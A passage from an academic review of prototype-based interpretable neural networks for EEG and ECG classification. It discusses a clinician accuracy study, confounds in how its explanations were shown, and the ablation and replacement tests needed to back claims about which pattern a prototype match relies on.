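In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) instead measured how accurately people classified EEGs. Their network, ProtoPMed-EEG, compares a 50-second EEG with whole-sample prototypes and assigns it to one of six classes, including seizures and several seizure-like patterns. Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 samples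 twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Some had help in the first round and others in the second.

Mean accuracy rose from 47 per cent without help to 71 per cent with it, and all eight participants improved significantly. Their average time per sample rose from 25 to 32 seconds. The study used samples on which experts largely agreed, so the gain may differ for the ambiguous EEGs that are common in intensive care.

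It isn't clear how much the prototypes contributed to this. The screen showed a prototype beside the sample and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities, so a participant could have ignored the prototype and picked the class with the longest bar. Participants agreed with one another 62 per cent of the time with help, up from 47 per cent without it, as one would expect if they were all following the same bars. A third condition with the bar chart but no prototype would have separated the two effects.

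Barnett and colleagues say that their explanations have "perfect fidelity" because they follow the same steps as the prediction. But they acknowledge that users must infer how the network weighs qualities such as amplitude or the distance between peaks when it scores the similarity of two samples. A user could become much more accurate with this system and still be wrong about why it rates two EEGs as similar.

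None of these studies measured whether people learned what the model does, which would require asking them to predict its behaviour. For example, participants could see an ECG with its explanation, then a copy with a narrower spike, and say whether the network's similarity score would rise, fall or stay the same. If people who had seen the prototypes predicted this no better than people who had seen only the diagnosis, they wouldn't have learned from the prototypes what the score depends on.

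### What a paper needs to report

Ratings are enough to support the claim that a prototype is a clear example of its class. Before a paper claims that the prototype shows the pattern the model used, it should report how much the displayed prototypes and the others each contribute to the class score. It should also report the similarity score and class probability when filler replaces the matched segment, and when filler replaces everything else. These results should cover a random sample of test series, including misclassified ones. The replacement tests need the class probability for a filler-only series as a baseline, other segments of the same length as a control, and at least two kinds of filler.

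Such results would justify a claim about the interval, but a claim about the pattern also needs evidence that the match doesn't depend on signal outside the interval and that it weakens when the supposedly important property changes. Presenting the pattern as typical of the class, and not just of one trained network, requires showing that it reappears when the network is trained with other seeds. A planted-pattern test can also reveal whether an explanation method highlights the wrong place, provided that the classifier depends on the planted pattern.

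For the infarction example from the introduction, Sethi and colleagues suggest that the match is based on the raised ST segment. One could test this by lowering only the ST segment in the highlighted beat to the baseline and recomputing the similarity score, which was originally 9.09. As a control, one could change another part of the same beat by the same amount. If only the first change lowered the score substantially, that would be good evidence for the suggestion. If the score stayed close to 9 after the first change, the match would not be based on the raised ST segment, even though the raised segment is a correct reason for the diagnosis.
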